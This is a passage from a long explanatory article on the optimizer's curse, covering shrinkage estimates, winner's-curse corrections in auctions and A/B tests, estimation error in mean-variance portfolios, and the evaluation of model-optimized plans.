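The original paper put the disappointment at a spacing of one at only 0.22, because of an error in the simulation. The old figures still appear, for example, in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019). They match the gap between the highest estimate and the value of the truly best option, which is only the right-hand part of the chain. If the three options are worth −1, 0 and 1, the highest estimate averages 1.22, but the chosen option is worth only 0.68 on average, so the total disappointment is 0.54. Of this, 0.22 is overestimation and 0.32 is a real loss from sometimes choosing a worse option.

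Disappointment is therefore a poor guide to how good a decision was, because it is greatest when all the options are equally good and no other choice would have been better.

The disappointment is smaller when the options share some of their errors. In Smith and Winkler's example, a study compares several ways to develop an oil field, using the same estimate of how much oil is there. If that estimate is too high, every option looks better than it is, but none gains an advantage over the others. For equally good options with normally distributed errors, a correlation of ρ between the errors multiplies the disappointment by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it. The shared error can still make any single forecast badly wrong, but it is as likely to make the forecast too low as too high.

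### Oil leases and company projects

Oil companies encountered a version of the curse in auctions. According to AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*, Atlantic Richfield once won every lease it bid on in a sale, which strained its budget for a couple of years. It asked three employees, Ed Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell, to prevent a repeat. In 1971 they argued that when several companies estimate the value of the same tract, the winner tends to be one that has overestimated it, which they called the winner's curse. They wrote that a company may feel fine after beating two or three rivals but should feel "ill" after beating 50.

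Thaler (1988) reviews their evidence and later work in *The Winner's Curse*. In the 1969 sale on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totalled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million. The gap shows how widely the companies disagreed, but not that the winners overpaid. A later study of 1,223 Gulf of Mexico leases sold between 1954 and 1969 found that companies lost an average of $192,128 per lease and that 62% of the leases were dry.

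Another team analysed the same sales with a lower discount rate and other changes, and found that the companies made a profit. But 12 of the 18 most active bidders would have earned more if they had cut all their bids by some fixed proportion. *Uncertainty, Experience and the "Winner's Curse" in OCS Lease Bidding* found that when a tract's value was very uncertain, companies bid less if more rivals were bidding, which suggests that some of them allowed for the curse. The data fit the theory but don't show that every company overbid.

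An auction selects among many companies' estimates of one tract, but the optimizer's curse affects a single company choosing among its own estimates of many options. K. C. Brown described this effect in 1974 for investment projects. Rasmusen (1992) explains in *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition* that forecasts for the projects a company adopts will look too optimistic because it turns down the projects with low forecasts.

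Rasmusen also cites a survey of finance officers at large US companies, 80% of whom thought proposals overstated revenue. Some blamed deliberate exaggeration (37%) and others inexperience (36%). Selection could also produce some of the overstatement, even if every forecaster were honest and skilled, because a proposal that reaches a finance officer has usually beaten others already. The survey collected only opinions, so it cannot show how much each cause contributed.

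In 1984 Harrison and March coined the term "postdecision surprise" for the difference between what a decision delivers and what the decision maker expected. Smith and Winkler adopted the term but point out that decision makers rarely learn the true value of the option they chose. The curse is therefore much harder to measure than to prove.

### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what people knew before the analysis. Suppose experience suggests that the true values of similar projects follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation τ. This distribution is called the prior. An estimate V equals the true value μ plus an independent normal error with standard deviation σ. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each possible μ, given V, is proportional to

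exp(−(μ − m)²/2τ²) × exp(−(V − μ)²/2σ²).

The first factor gets smaller as μ moves away from the prior mean, and the second gets smaller as μ moves away from the estimate. The product is another normal curve, so its mean is at its peak, where (μ − m)/τ² = (V − μ)/σ². Solving for μ gives

adjusted value = m + w(V − m), where w = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

This is the simplest form of shrinkage, and a noisier estimate moves further towards the prior mean. Suppose a company is choosing between two projects, and its past projects suggest a prior for each project's value with a mean of $0 and a standard deviation of $5 million.

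| Project | Estimate | Standard deviation of the error | Weight w | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 10 | 25/125 = 0.20 | 2.4 |
| B | 8 | 2 | 25/29 = 0.86 | 6.9 |

A has the higher raw estimate, but B has a much higher adjusted value. Few projects are really worth 12, and estimates as rough as A's are often off by that much.

If the two estimates were equally noisy, both would have the same weight and their order could not change. With an error of 5 for each project, the weight is one half, so 12 becomes 6 and 8 becomes 4. The company would still choose A, but would budget for a gain of 6 instead of 12.

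Even then, the adjustment can affect whether the company adopts a new policy at all. Rasmusen considers a firm whose current policy earns a known profit of 100, while possible new policies earn 90 on average with a standard deviation of 15. If the error in the estimate for a new policy has a standard deviation of 15, the estimate must reach 110 before the policy is worth adopting. If the error's standard deviation is 40, the estimate must reach 171. In this example, managers are right to reject a proposal that looks 8% better than the current policy, though they may seem too cautious.

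In a July blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (Gelman, 2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman writes that the problem is an overly optimistic estimate of the decisions' total value, not bad decisions. This is right when the estimates are equally noisy, but projects A and B show that uneven noise can also lead to bad decisions.

Gelman's own example is a decision tree in which someone chooses between two options in each of many situations. Suppose a clinic picks whichever of two treatments looks better for each of 100 groups of patients, and the treatments are equally good. The clinic overestimates the benefit by 0.56σ per group on average, or 56σ in total, while random variation in the total has a standard deviation of only about 8σ. With more groups, the total is even more certain to be too high. Overestimates add up in a similar way for an investor who sets hundreds of portfolio weights.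 In 2007 Gelman and two colleagues proposed two remedies. A hierarchical model estimates the prior from the data, and a parametric bootstrap simulates new data from a fitted model to find out how large the overestimate tends to be.

### Why shrinkage works

If the prior is right, a decision maker who chooses by adjusted values will not be disappointed on average. The adjusted value is the average true value over all cases that would produce the same estimates. Since the choice depends only on the estimates, it cannot favour cases in which the true value is below that average. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a short proof of this, and also proves that choosing by adjusted values leads, on average, to options at least as good as those with the highest raw estimates.

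This doesn't contradict the earlier theorem, because adjusted values are not unbiased in the sense the theorem requires. If the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5, and the estimation error also has a standard deviation of 5, a project truly worth 10 gets an adjusted value of only 5 on average. Shrinkage undervalues outstanding projects, but it avoids overvaluing the larger number that only looked outstanding because of lucky errors.

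A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a blog post about Smith and Winkler's paper, objected that the adjusted values are also estimates, so the same problem should arise again. The objection has some merit if the prior is wrong, but with the right prior the problem does not recur, because the adjusted values already allow for the noise that causes it.

### Where the prior comes from

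Ben-Haim asks where a decision maker would get these probability distributions. A rough idea of them is sometimes enough to make the choice. In the example, project B stays ahead of A unless the prior's standard deviation is above 13.7, or its mean is above 6.8 with the standard deviation still at 5. But the reported values are more sensitive to the prior. Raising its standard deviation from 5 to 10 raises A's adjusted value from 2.4 to 6.

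People who know little about a set of options tend to choose a wide prior, but *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* warns that this leaves part of the disappointment in place. A very wide prior hardly changes the estimates. It would be correct only if the true values were that far apart, and then the noise would seldom affect which option won.

A hierarchical model avoids guessing the prior. In the simplest version, the variance of the estimates equals the variance of the true values plus the variance of the errors. If a large set of estimates has a standard deviation of 13 and the errors have a standard deviation of 12, the true values have a standard deviation of √(169 − 144) = 5. The weight on each estimate is then 25/169, or about 0.15. If the forecasts for the forty designs varied no more than survey error alone would explain, the model would shrink them all to their average,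 which is the right answer when the designs are equally good.

This needs a good number of options, because it is hard to infer the spread of true values from just three estimates. It also needs a judgement about which options are similar, since shrinking an unusual project's estimate towards the average of ordinary ones could hide what makes it valuable.

The shape of the error distribution also matters. Suppose 19 out of 20 estimates have an error with a standard deviation of 2, but one in 20 contains a blunder, such as a misplaced decimal point, that raises the standard deviation to 100. With the same prior as before, the adjusted value is about 11.2 for an estimate of 16 but only about 4.6 for an estimate of 20, because an estimate that high is more likely to come from a blunder than from a project worth nearly 20.

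When errors have such heavy tails, a higher estimate can be a reason to choose a different option, even if all the estimates are equally reliable beforehand. Rasmusen states that the adjusted value always rises with the estimate when the true values and the errors have symmetric distributions with a single peak. This example meets those conditions and is a counterexample. It also resembles the case of Dantzig's vinegar, whose remarkable score came from a false entry in the data.

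### Shrinkage in A/B tests

Heavy tails in the true values have the opposite effect. If a few options really are far better than the rest, a normal prior shrinks their estimates too much. This matters for internet companies, which run thousands of A/B tests, each comparing users randomly given a changed version of a product with users who have the old one. The companies launch the changes that did well, so the measured benefits of launched changes tend to be too high.

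Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, describe a method for such tests at Meta. Ordinary shrinkage uses the same prior variance τ² for every test. Their method replaces it with (V² + τ²)/4, where V is the measured effect and the prior mean is zero, so it shrinks large effects by a smaller proportion. Suppose τ and the standard error are both 1. Ordinary shrinkage turns a measured effect of 1 into 0.5 and an effect of 10 into 5, while the new method turns them into 0.33 and 9.6. This is sensible if the effect of 10 is real, but if it came from a fault in the software that records the data, the method would leave most of the mistake in the estimate.

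In simulations with a correct normal prior, ordinary shrinkage completely removed the bias from selection. When the true effects had very heavy tails, ordinary shrinkage did worse than no correction, while the new method still helped. Mudd and colleagues also tested the methods on 167 real experiments that Meta had repeated on new samples, comparing each method's estimate from the first experiment with the result of the second. The average error was 1.280 thousandths for the raw estimates, 1.121 for ordinary shrinkage and 1.012 for the new method, which was 21% lower than for the raw estimates. The repeat results are also noisy, so even a perfect estimate would have shown some error.

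They also explain that shrinkage with a correct prior is enough when a company tests many different changes and launches those that pass a set threshold. But if the company tests one change repeatedly and keeps only the successful tests, the analysis must also account for the discarded ones.

### Corrections that need no prior

Another solution is to use separate data to choose an option and to estimate its value. If a company has two independent, unbiased estimates of each option, it can choose with the first and report the second. The second estimate did not affect the choice, so it is right on average whichever option wins. But each step uses only part of the data, so the company will choose the wrong option more often or have a less precise estimate of the one it chose.

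Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2019), in *Inference on Winners*, correct the winner's estimate without setting data aside. With two options, they use the fact that the winner's estimate must have been higher than the runner-up's. The corrected value is the true value for which, given that condition, the winner's estimate would be equally likely to fall above or below the one observed. Suppose both errors have a standard deviation of 1 and the runner-up's estimate is 1. If the winner's estimate is 3, the corrected value is 2.97, because selection adds little bias when the win is so clear. A winning estimate of 1.2 would be corrected to −2.1.

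A correction that drastic is often useless in practice, so Andrews and colleagues also propose a hybrid. It limits the corrected value to a range wide enough to be reliable for all the options at once.

They try both methods on a fundraising experiment in which a charity sent 50,083 previous donors either a standard letter or one of 36 versions of an offer to match donations. The best version raised $1.52 per letter, with a conventional 95% confidence interval of $0.83 to $2.20. The first correction reduces this estimate to −$7.49, which is impossible for a donation. The hybrid gives $0.20, with an interval of $0.19 to $1.47.

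The hybrid figure also looks too low. The standard letter raised $0.81, and the matching offers raised $0.92 on average. Shrinking the winner towards the average offer would give an estimate between $0.92 and $1.52, which seems more plausible if the 36 versions had broadly similar effects. The hybrid does not use that similarity. In simulations based on the experiment, the raw estimate was too high almost every time, by a median of $0.61. The hybrid removed most of this bias, but its typical error was no smaller, at $0.64.

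In a second application, shrinkage usually gives more accurate estimates, but its intervals are unreliable. Andrews and colleagues simulated choosing neighbourhoods based on estimates of how much children from poorer families who grow up there earn as adults. In each of the 50 largest US commuting zones, they selected the top third of neighbourhoods by these estimates. Conventional 95% intervals for the advantage of the chosen neighbourhoods almost never contained the true value. Shrinkage with an estimated prior usually had the smallest typical error, but its intervals contained the true value less than 1% of the time in some zones and over 90% in others. The hybrid intervals contained it about 95% of the time in every zone.

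A housing authority could therefore reasonably use shrinkage for its best single estimate and the hybrid for the range it reports. On the real data, the hybrid estimates were lower than the raw ones but still clearly indicated a benefit from moving to the chosen neighbourhoods.

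## Limiting the effect of estimation error in mean-variance portfolios

A company that picks the wrong project from a list takes on one disappointing project. An investor also decides how much of each asset to hold, and can sell some assets short (borrow them, sell them and buy them back later) to buy more of others. If an estimation error makes one asset look better than it is, the investor can end up with a position in it worth several times their total wealth.

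### Markowitz's problem

In 1952 the economist Harry Markowitz proposed choosing a portfolio by its expected return and its variance, which measures how widely the return varies. Let μ be the list of the assets' expected returns above the return on cash, and w the share of the money in each. The covariance matrix Σ is a table of each asset's variance and of how closely each pair of assets moves together. The investor's problem is:

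Maximize w′μ − (γ/2) w′Σw.

Here w′μ is the portfolio's expected return, w′Σw is its variance, and γ is the investor's aversion to risk. At the best w, holding slightly more of any asset would raise the penalty for risk by as much as it raised the expected return. This means that μ = γΣw, and solving for w gives

w = (1/γ) Σ⁻¹μ.

The weights are therefore proportional to the inverse of the covariance matrix times the expected returns. Dividing each weight by their total gives a portfolio with all the money in the risky assets. When that total is positive, no portfolio has a higher Sharpe ratio, which is the expected return above cash divided by volatility (the standard deviation of returns). This method is called mean-variance optimization. The theory is correct if μ and Σ are known, but investors have to estimate both, usually from past returns.

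### Why similar assets get extreme weights

Suppose two assets each have a volatility of 20%, a true expected return of 5% and a correlation of 0.95. The best portfolio holds half of each. If the investor estimates the first asset's return at 6% instead of 5%, the formula gives weights of 227% for the first asset and −127% for the second. The portfolio's predicted return is 7.3%, but its true expected return is still 5%, and its volatility has risen from 19.7% to 22.7%.

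For two assets with the same volatility and a correlation of ρ, the share in the first asset is

½ + (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) × (μ₁ − μ₂)/(2(μ₁ + μ₂)).

The same error of one percentage point does little harm when the assets are unrelated and a great deal when they are nearly identical.

| Correlation | Share in the first asset | Share in the second asset |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 36% |
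| 0.8 | 91% | 9% |
| 0.95 | 227% | −127% |
| 0.99 | 955% | −855% |

This happens because the inverse matrix divides by variance. Buying a dollar of the first asset and shorting a dollar of the second has a volatility of only 6.3%, since most of the gains and losses cancel. With so little risk, an apparent profit of 1% a year is enough for the optimizer to take a large position in this combination. At a correlation of 0.95, the factor (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) is 39, so an error in the gap between the two estimates has 39 times the effect on the weights of an equal error in their sum. The nominal plan for PILOT4 was fragile for a similar reason, as it also depended on large terms cancelling. A large portfolio contains many combinations of assets that nearly cancel, and some of them look riskless only because the data are limited.

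An error of one point is small for an estimate made from real data. With ten years of data, the average return of an asset with 20% volatility has a standard error of 6.3 points. The gap between the average returns of the two assets in the example is easier to estimate, but its standard error is still 2 points. An error of that size in the estimate of the first asset's return would lead to weights of 375% and −275%, and a volatility of 28.5%. Reducing the standard error of the gap to half a point would take 160 years of data. Recording prices every day instead of every month makes estimates of Σ more accurate but barely improves estimates of μ, because the average return over a period depends on the prices at its start and end.

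### Michaud's argument and the early tests

In *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma*, Michaud (1989) argued that the main weakness of mean-variance optimization is that it magnifies errors in its inputs, an effect he named error maximization. The optimizer favours assets with high estimated returns, low estimated variances and low estimated correlations with the rest, so the optimizer's curse affects both which assets it picks and how much it invests in each. Michaud warned that without limits on the weights, the results could be worse than dividing the money equally. But he also wrote that optimization was better than many ad hoc methods at combining an investor's goals, constraints and information.

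J. D. Jobson and Bob Korkie had tested this by simulation in 1981. Such a simulation treats a chosen set of returns and risks as the truth, draws artificial histories from it, optimizes a portfolio on each history and scores that portfolio against the truth. *Estimation Error and Portfolio Optimization* (Michaud and Michaud, 2007) reports that the tests showed portfolios optimized without limits on their weights did worse than equally weighted ones and had essentially no practical value.

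A formula in Yuan and Zhou (2023), in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, gives an idea of the size of the loss. If S is the highest possible Sharpe ratio and η is the number of assets divided by the number of periods of data, then in large portfolios the optimized portfolio achieves about

S × √((1 − η)/(1 + η/S²)).

With twenty assets and 60 months of data, the investor gets a monthly Sharpe ratio of about 0.05 when the best possible is 0.2.

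In 1991 Michael Best and Robert Grauer found that when short sales were not allowed, a small increase in one asset's expected return could remove half the assets from a portfolio while barely changing the portfolio's expected return and volatility. Both sides of the later dispute could use this result. In 1993 Vijay Chopra and William Ziemba took ten stocks from the Dow Jones index, treated their returns from 1980 to 1989 as the truth, and measured how much an investor would lose from errors in each kind of input. The loss from errors in expected returns was more than ten times the loss from errors in variances and more than twenty times the loss from errors in covariances.

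### The comparison with equal weighting

In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) present the best-known evidence against optimization. They compared fourteen methods, many of them designed to deal with estimation error, with putting 1/N of the money in each of N assets. Across seven datasets, none of the fourteen was consistently better than this equal split. The details here come from a 2006 draft, *1/N*. Each month, the researchers estimated the inputs from the previous 120 months, chose a portfolio and recorded its return in the following month. The table shows monthly Sharpe ratios for ordinary mean-variance optimization.

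| Assets | Optimized with hindsight | Optimized on past data | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| US sectors | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| International stock indexes | 0.21 | −0.07 | 0.13 |
| US stocks grouped by size and value, with four factor portfolios | 0.54 | −0.003 | 0.18 |

The portfolios behind the middle column had absurd weights. The draft gives two different ranges for the weight on the world stock index, and the narrower one runs from −148,195% to 116,828%. Errors in the estimates explain only part of this. DeMiguel and colleagues also divided the weights by their total, which can be close to zero when some weights are positive and others negative. If the two assets in the earlier example had estimated returns of 6% and −5.9%, this step would put 232,100% of the money in the first asset. If the estimates were 5.9% and −6%, the total would be negative, so the investor would short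 the asset that looked better.

An optimizer that requires the weights to add up to 100% from the start avoids this. For an investor with a risk aversion of 5, it would put 645% in the first asset in both cases. *In Defense of Portfolio Optimisation* (Allen, Lizieri and Satchell, 2019) compared the two approaches in simulations where the investor had almost no ability to forecast returns. With 100 stocks, the rescaled portfolios had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.01, compared with 0.06 or 0.11 for the constrained portfolios, depending on risk aversion, and 0.16 for equal weighting. Rescaling therefore exaggerated how badly ordinary optimization performed, but the constrained portfolios still did worse than equal weighting.

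DeMiguel and colleagues also calculated how much data optimization would need to beat equal weighting. If the covariance matrix is known and only the expected returns have to be estimated from M months of data, optimization is better on average when

S² − E² > N/M,

where S is the highest possible Sharpe ratio and E is the Sharpe ratio of equal weights. The left side is the most that optimization could gain, and the right side is the cost of estimating N expected returns. For values based on the US stock market, S = 0.15 and E = 0.12, so 25 assets need 25/(0.0225 − 0.0144) = 3,086 months, or 257 years. Fifty assets need twice as long.

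These figures depend heavily on how good equal weighting already is, though they are often quoted as if they applied to every portfolio. If S is 0.40 and E is 0.20, 25 assets need only 208 months of data. Yuan and Zhou prove that equal weighting approaches the best possible portfolio as the number of assets grows, provided that a single factor, such as the market as a whole, drives all the returns and the remaining risks average out. DeMiguel and colleagues used a model of this kind for their own simulations. The best possible Sharpe ratio was 0.148, and equal weighting reached 0.136 with ten assets and 0.147 with fifty, so no method could have beaten it by much. When they made the risks of individual assets much larger, the Sharpe ratio of equal weighting with ten assets fell to 0.084, and optimization on 360 months of data did better.

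Real markets are probably somewhere in between. In *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark*, Gelmini and Uberti (2024) repeated the original comparison with newer data and found that equal weighting is still hard to beat.

### The case for optimization

In 2006 Mark Kritzman, an investment researcher, argued that critics had exaggerated the effect of estimation error. *Error Maximization*, a chapter in a later book that he co-wrote, sets out the reasoning. Errors can greatly change the weights of similar assets, but similar assets have similar returns, so the wrong portfolio will perform much like the right one. When assets are very different, small errors hardly change the weights.

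The two-asset example mostly supports this if the investor can't sell short. The worst mistake is to hold only one of the assets, which raises volatility from 19.7% to 20%. The argument is weaker if short sales are allowed. DeMiguel and colleagues give an example with a correlation of 0.99, where an error of one percentage point leads to weights of 635% and −535%. Volatility rises from 20% to 26% with no gain in expected return. That increase is smaller than one might expect from such extreme weights, but the investor must also pay to borrow and trade more than five times the value of the portfolio.

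Michaud (2019) replied by testing Kritzman's two examples. He treated Kritzman's inputs as the truth, simulated 60 months of returns many times, and averaged the optimized portfolios' scores. The scores below are for the first example, which divides money among eight similar national stock indexes. A higher risk aversion means a heavier penalty for variance.

| Risk aversion | Best possible portfolio | Equal weights | Optimized on simulated data |
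|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.6 | 4.5 | 3.4 |
| 1 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −2.0 |

The optimized portfolios had an average Sharpe ratio of 0.30, compared with 0.35 for equal weights and 0.37 for the best possible portfolio. In the second example, with four very different indexes, optimization did about as well as equal weighting.

Michaud has a commercial interest in the dispute, because he is chief executive of New Frontier Advisors, which has the exclusive licence to a patented alternative called resampling. His test is still a fair reply to the claim that errors among similar assets hardly matter, since the loss from those errors in the test was larger than any possible gain from optimization. But the test assumes that the investor has only five years of data and no other information, an assumption that defenders of optimization reject.

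Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2010), in *In Defense of Optimization*, attribute the apparent success of equal weighting to estimating expected returns from short rolling samples, which often gives implausible figures. They found that optimized portfolios usually did better with even simple estimates from longer periods. Cornuéjols, Elçi and Köppe (2022), in *Portfolio optimization in the presence of estimation errors*, simulated portfolios with no short sales and a known covariance matrix. Portfolios based on a single observation of returns earned less than equal weights, but those based on 24 observations did much better. This quick improvement is consistent with the figure of 257 years, because the assets had quite different expected returns and the ban on short sales limited the damage from errors.

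By contrast, Allen and colleagues argue that real investors try to forecast returns instead of copying past averages. They point out that Markowitz expected the inputs to include judgement. In their simulations, the investor's forecasts had a correlation of 0.07 with actual returns, which is equivalent to guessing the direction correctly 53.5% of the time. The table shows monthly Sharpe ratios for the less cautious of their two investors.

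| Number of stocks | Optimized, almost no skill | Optimized, modest skill | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.06 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| 500 | 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.16 |

More stocks give a skilled forecaster more chances to use that skill, but without skill they just mean more errors. The last figure for modest skill is unrealistically high, because 0.84 a month is about 2.9 a year, and few funds sustain anything close to that. It depends on forecasting errors being independent across 500 stocks, but an analyst who is wrong about one bank will often be wrong about others for the same reason.

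The researchers then tested real stocks in Asia, Europe and the United States from 2000 to 2014, choosing from a pool of 1,500 to 3,000 each month. They forecast returns from seven simple measures, such as dividend yield and recent changes in expected earnings. Trading costs were 0.5%, and no position could exceed a stock's average daily trading volume. They included a minimum-variance portfolio, which is built to have the lowest risk without using return forecasts.

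| Region | Optimized, range over seven forecasts | Average of the seven | Minimum variance | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia without Japan | 0.26 to 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Europe | 0.22 to 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| United States | 0.05 to 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.11 |

This is good evidence that optimization can beat equal weighting after costs, although few of the differences in the United States were statistically significant. It is much weaker evidence for the value of forecasting, because the minimum-variance portfolio did almost as well as the average forecast-based portfolio in Asia and Europe, and better than all of them in the United States. Most of the advantage probably came from measuring risk well. Allen and colleagues acknowledge that their simple risk model, which assumes that stocks move together only through the market, may have helped by reducing errors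 in the covariance matrix.

They also argue that the formula of DeMiguel and colleagues favours optimization when it is applied to the Sharpe ratios observed in the datasets. But selection inflates the highest Sharpe ratio in past data. The square of that ratio is too high by at least N/M on average, which equals the loss from estimation error in the formula. For the international indexes, with N = 9 assets and M = 379 months, the observed gain is 0.027 and the loss is 0.024, so optimization appears better. Subtracting the inflation leaves a gain of about 0.004, which is far smaller than the loss, so equal weighting is better. The same correction reverses the result for US industries but not for the other four datasets.

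### What each remedy assumes

The remedies differ mainly in their assumptions about the error. Weight limits treat very large positions as mistakes. The most common limit is a ban on short sales, and DeMiguel and colleagues show that this has the same effect as raising the estimated returns of the assets the optimizer would otherwise short. In the two-asset example, the ban puts 100% of the portfolio in the first asset and 0% in the second. Raising the second asset's estimated return from 5% to 5.7% would produce the same portfolio, so the ban in effect shrinks the gap between the two estimates from 1 percentage point to 0.3.

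Covariance shrinkage pulls the estimated matrix towards a simpler one, such as one in which every pair of assets has the same correlation. The rationale is that unusually high or low correlations are partly noise. Shrinking the correlation in the example a fifth of the way towards 0.5 gives 0.86 and reduces the weights to 110% and −10%. Although the original correlation was right, the change helps because it raises the estimated risk of buying one asset and shorting the other. Shrinkage does not correct the expected returns.

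The Black-Litterman method, which Fischer Black and Robert Litterman published in 1992, assumes that market prices are roughly right. It calculates the expected returns, γΣw, that would make the market's weights optimal, and blends these with the investor's views according to how confident the investor is in each. If the market holds equal amounts of the two assets, their implied returns are equal. If an investor expects the first to return one percentage point more than the second, and trusts this view as much as the market-implied returns, the blended returns differ by half a point and the optimal weights are 148% and −48%.

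Resampling assumes that other estimates near the investor's own are also plausible. As Michaud and Michaud describe it, a computer draws many alternative sets of returns and risks around the original estimates, finds the optimal portfolios for each set, and averages the weights of corresponding portfolios. For an investor who can't sell short and cares only about return, ordinary optimization puts everything in whichever of two assets has the higher estimated return. In an example with ten years of data, that asset has the higher return in 69% of the draws, so resampling puts 69% of the money in it.

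The next table compares the yearly Sharpe ratios for these settings. In one column the estimated gap between the assets is an error, and in the other it is real.

| Method | Weights | Sharpe ratio if both assets truly return 5% | Sharpe ratio if they truly return 6% and 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 227%, −127% | 0.220 | 0.320 |
| Black-Litterman | 148%, −48% | 0.242 | 0.313 |
| Covariance shrinkage | 110%, −10% | 0.249 | 0.303 |
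| No short sales | 100%, 0% | 0.250 | 0.300 |
| Resampling, no short sales | 69%, 31% | 0.253 | 0.288 |
| Equal weights | 50%, 50% | 0.253 | 0.279 |

Methods that do better when the gap is an estimation error do worse when it is real. Their ranking could change with other settings, since an investor can make most of these corrections stronger or weaker. The investor needs to judge how far to trust the estimates.

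### How the remedies performed

The evidence from real returns is strongest for weight limits, but it suggests that they are not enough alone. In the draft by DeMiguel and colleagues, mean-variance optimization without short sales had a lower Sharpe ratio than equal weighting in four of the six datasets they report. Shrinking the expected returns without limiting the weights did worse than equal weighting in five of the six, because the shrinkage was too weak to move the weights far from those of ordinary optimization.

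The minimum-variance portfolio, which ignores the estimated returns, worked better. Its weight on the world index stayed between −140% and 124%. When short sales were also ruled out, it had a higher Sharpe ratio than equal weighting in four of the six datasets, though at most one of these differences was statistically significant. It also required more trading than equal weighting. The improvement from ignoring estimated returns fits Chopra and Ziemba's finding that errors in expected returns do the most damage, and the strong results for minimum variance in the tests by Allen and colleagues.

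There is also evidence that covariance shrinkage improves performance (Mynbayeva, Lamb and Zhao, 2021), but it overlaps with weight limits. Jagannathan and Ma (2003) showed that ruling out short sales in a minimum-variance portfolio has much the same effect as shrinking the covariance matrix. With that limit in place, the unadjusted matrix performed almost as well as more sophisticated estimates, so an investor who already rules out short sales may gain little from shrinkage.

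The results for resampling are mixed, and many come from its inventors. In 2003 Markowitz and Nilufer Usmen compared it with ordinary optimization using Bayesian estimates, which combine the data with prior beliefs, and resampling did better every time. Campbell Harvey and two colleagues repeated the comparison in 2008 with different ways of computing the portfolios, and the two methods roughly tied. In a second test, which Harvey's team designed, the Bayesian estimates always did better. *Defense of Markowitz-Usmen* (2008), from Michaud's firm, replied that the repeat had computed the resampled portfolios poorly and that the second test did not represent practical investing.

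The firm has also published unfavourable results. *When Michaud Optimization Fails* examines simulations in which resampling did worse than ordinary optimization. It attributes this to perverse combinations of risk and return in the simulated inputs, but warns that professional investors' inputs may often be similar. Resampling seems a reasonable way to avoid extreme portfolios, but these studies don't show that it is reliably better than using more careful estimates.

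Black-Litterman is the hardest method to judge. *Deconstructing Black-Litterman* (2012) concludes that the method has limited investment value, but this is another paper from Michaud's firm, which sells a competing method. Any test also depends on the views the investor supplies. With no views, Black-Litterman returns the market portfolio. In the draft by DeMiguel and colleagues, that portfolio had a lower Sharpe ratio than equal weighting in every dataset.

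Yuan and Zhou propose combining equal weighting with an optimized portfolio. They calculate the mixture that should give the highest Sharpe ratio, and find that it beats equal weighting when there are few assets relative to the length of the data. With many assets the mixture fails, because the optimized part contains too much error. For large portfolios, they instead add strategies based on known anomalies in stock returns or on machine learning. This improved performance substantially when those strategies were profitable, but Yuan and Zhou warn that they may not stay profitable.

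## Measuring what an optimized plan delivers: refugee placement

An investor can test a new way of choosing portfolios on old price data, because the data show what every asset earned, including those the investor didn't hold. For most decisions about people, there is no record of how the alternatives would have turned out. If a government sends a refugee to Zurich, nobody finds out whether that person would have found work sooner in Geneva. Evaluating different placements therefore requires estimating outcomes that nobody observed.

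Analysts usually fill in the missing outcomes with a model. They fit it to past decisions and outcomes, search for the decisions it rates highest, and report the value it predicts for those decisions. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) calls this model-based evaluation. Because the search favours decisions the model overrates, scoring the plan with the same model counts those errors as benefits.

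To find out how common this is, Bastani and colleagues searched ten years of *Management Science*, a leading journal, for papers that fit a model to data, optimize a decision with it and report an improvement. They used a language model to narrow 875 search results to 111 papers, then read those and kept 55. Fifty-three of the 55 evaluated the new plan with the same family of model used to choose it, and 35 of those used the same fitted model. The most common defence, in 25 papers, was that the model predicted accurately. Only four papers fitted a second model to separate data to evaluate the plan, and none of the 53 had data from a randomized trial. The survey shows that researchers often report improvements without having checked them against outcomes, but it covers only one journal and doesn't show that the improvements were false.

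### An accurate model and a worthless plan

An example from Bastani and colleagues, retold here with a clinic and doses, shows why accuracy is a weak defence. The clinic must choose a dose t between 0 and 1. The benefit rises in a straight line from 0 to a peak of 100 at dose t₀, then falls in a straight line back to 0 at the full dose. Past patients received random doses spread evenly over the range, and there were so many of them that chance plays no part. The clinic's analyst assumes that the benefit is proportional to the dose and fits a line βt by least squares. The best slope is the average of dose times benefit, divided by the average squared dose:

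β = [100(1 + t₀)/6] ÷ (1/3) = 50(1 + t₀).

Because this line only rises, the optimizer picks the full dose and promises a benefit of 50(1 + t₀). The real benefit is zero.

| Dose at which the benefit peaks | Typical prediction error | Variation the line explains | Promised benefit | Real benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 18.0 | 61% | 95 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 5.8 | 96% | 99.5 | 0 |
| 0.999 | 1.8 | 99.6% | 99.95 | 0 |

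As the peak moves closer to the full dose, the line fits past outcomes better and also predicts a better outcome for the new plan. Its large errors occur only in a narrow range of doses that few past patients received, but the new plan gives every patient a dose in that range.

Using one half of the data to choose and the other half to estimate the value works when estimates are unbiased, but it doesn't help here. The second half produces the same line, because the error comes from the line's shape and not from noise. The right answer is in the second half only as the patients' actual outcomes. If the peak is at 0.99, the patients who happened to receive a dose above 0.999 had an average benefit of 5. Only one patient in every thousand received such a dose, so a clinic with a few hundred records might have none.

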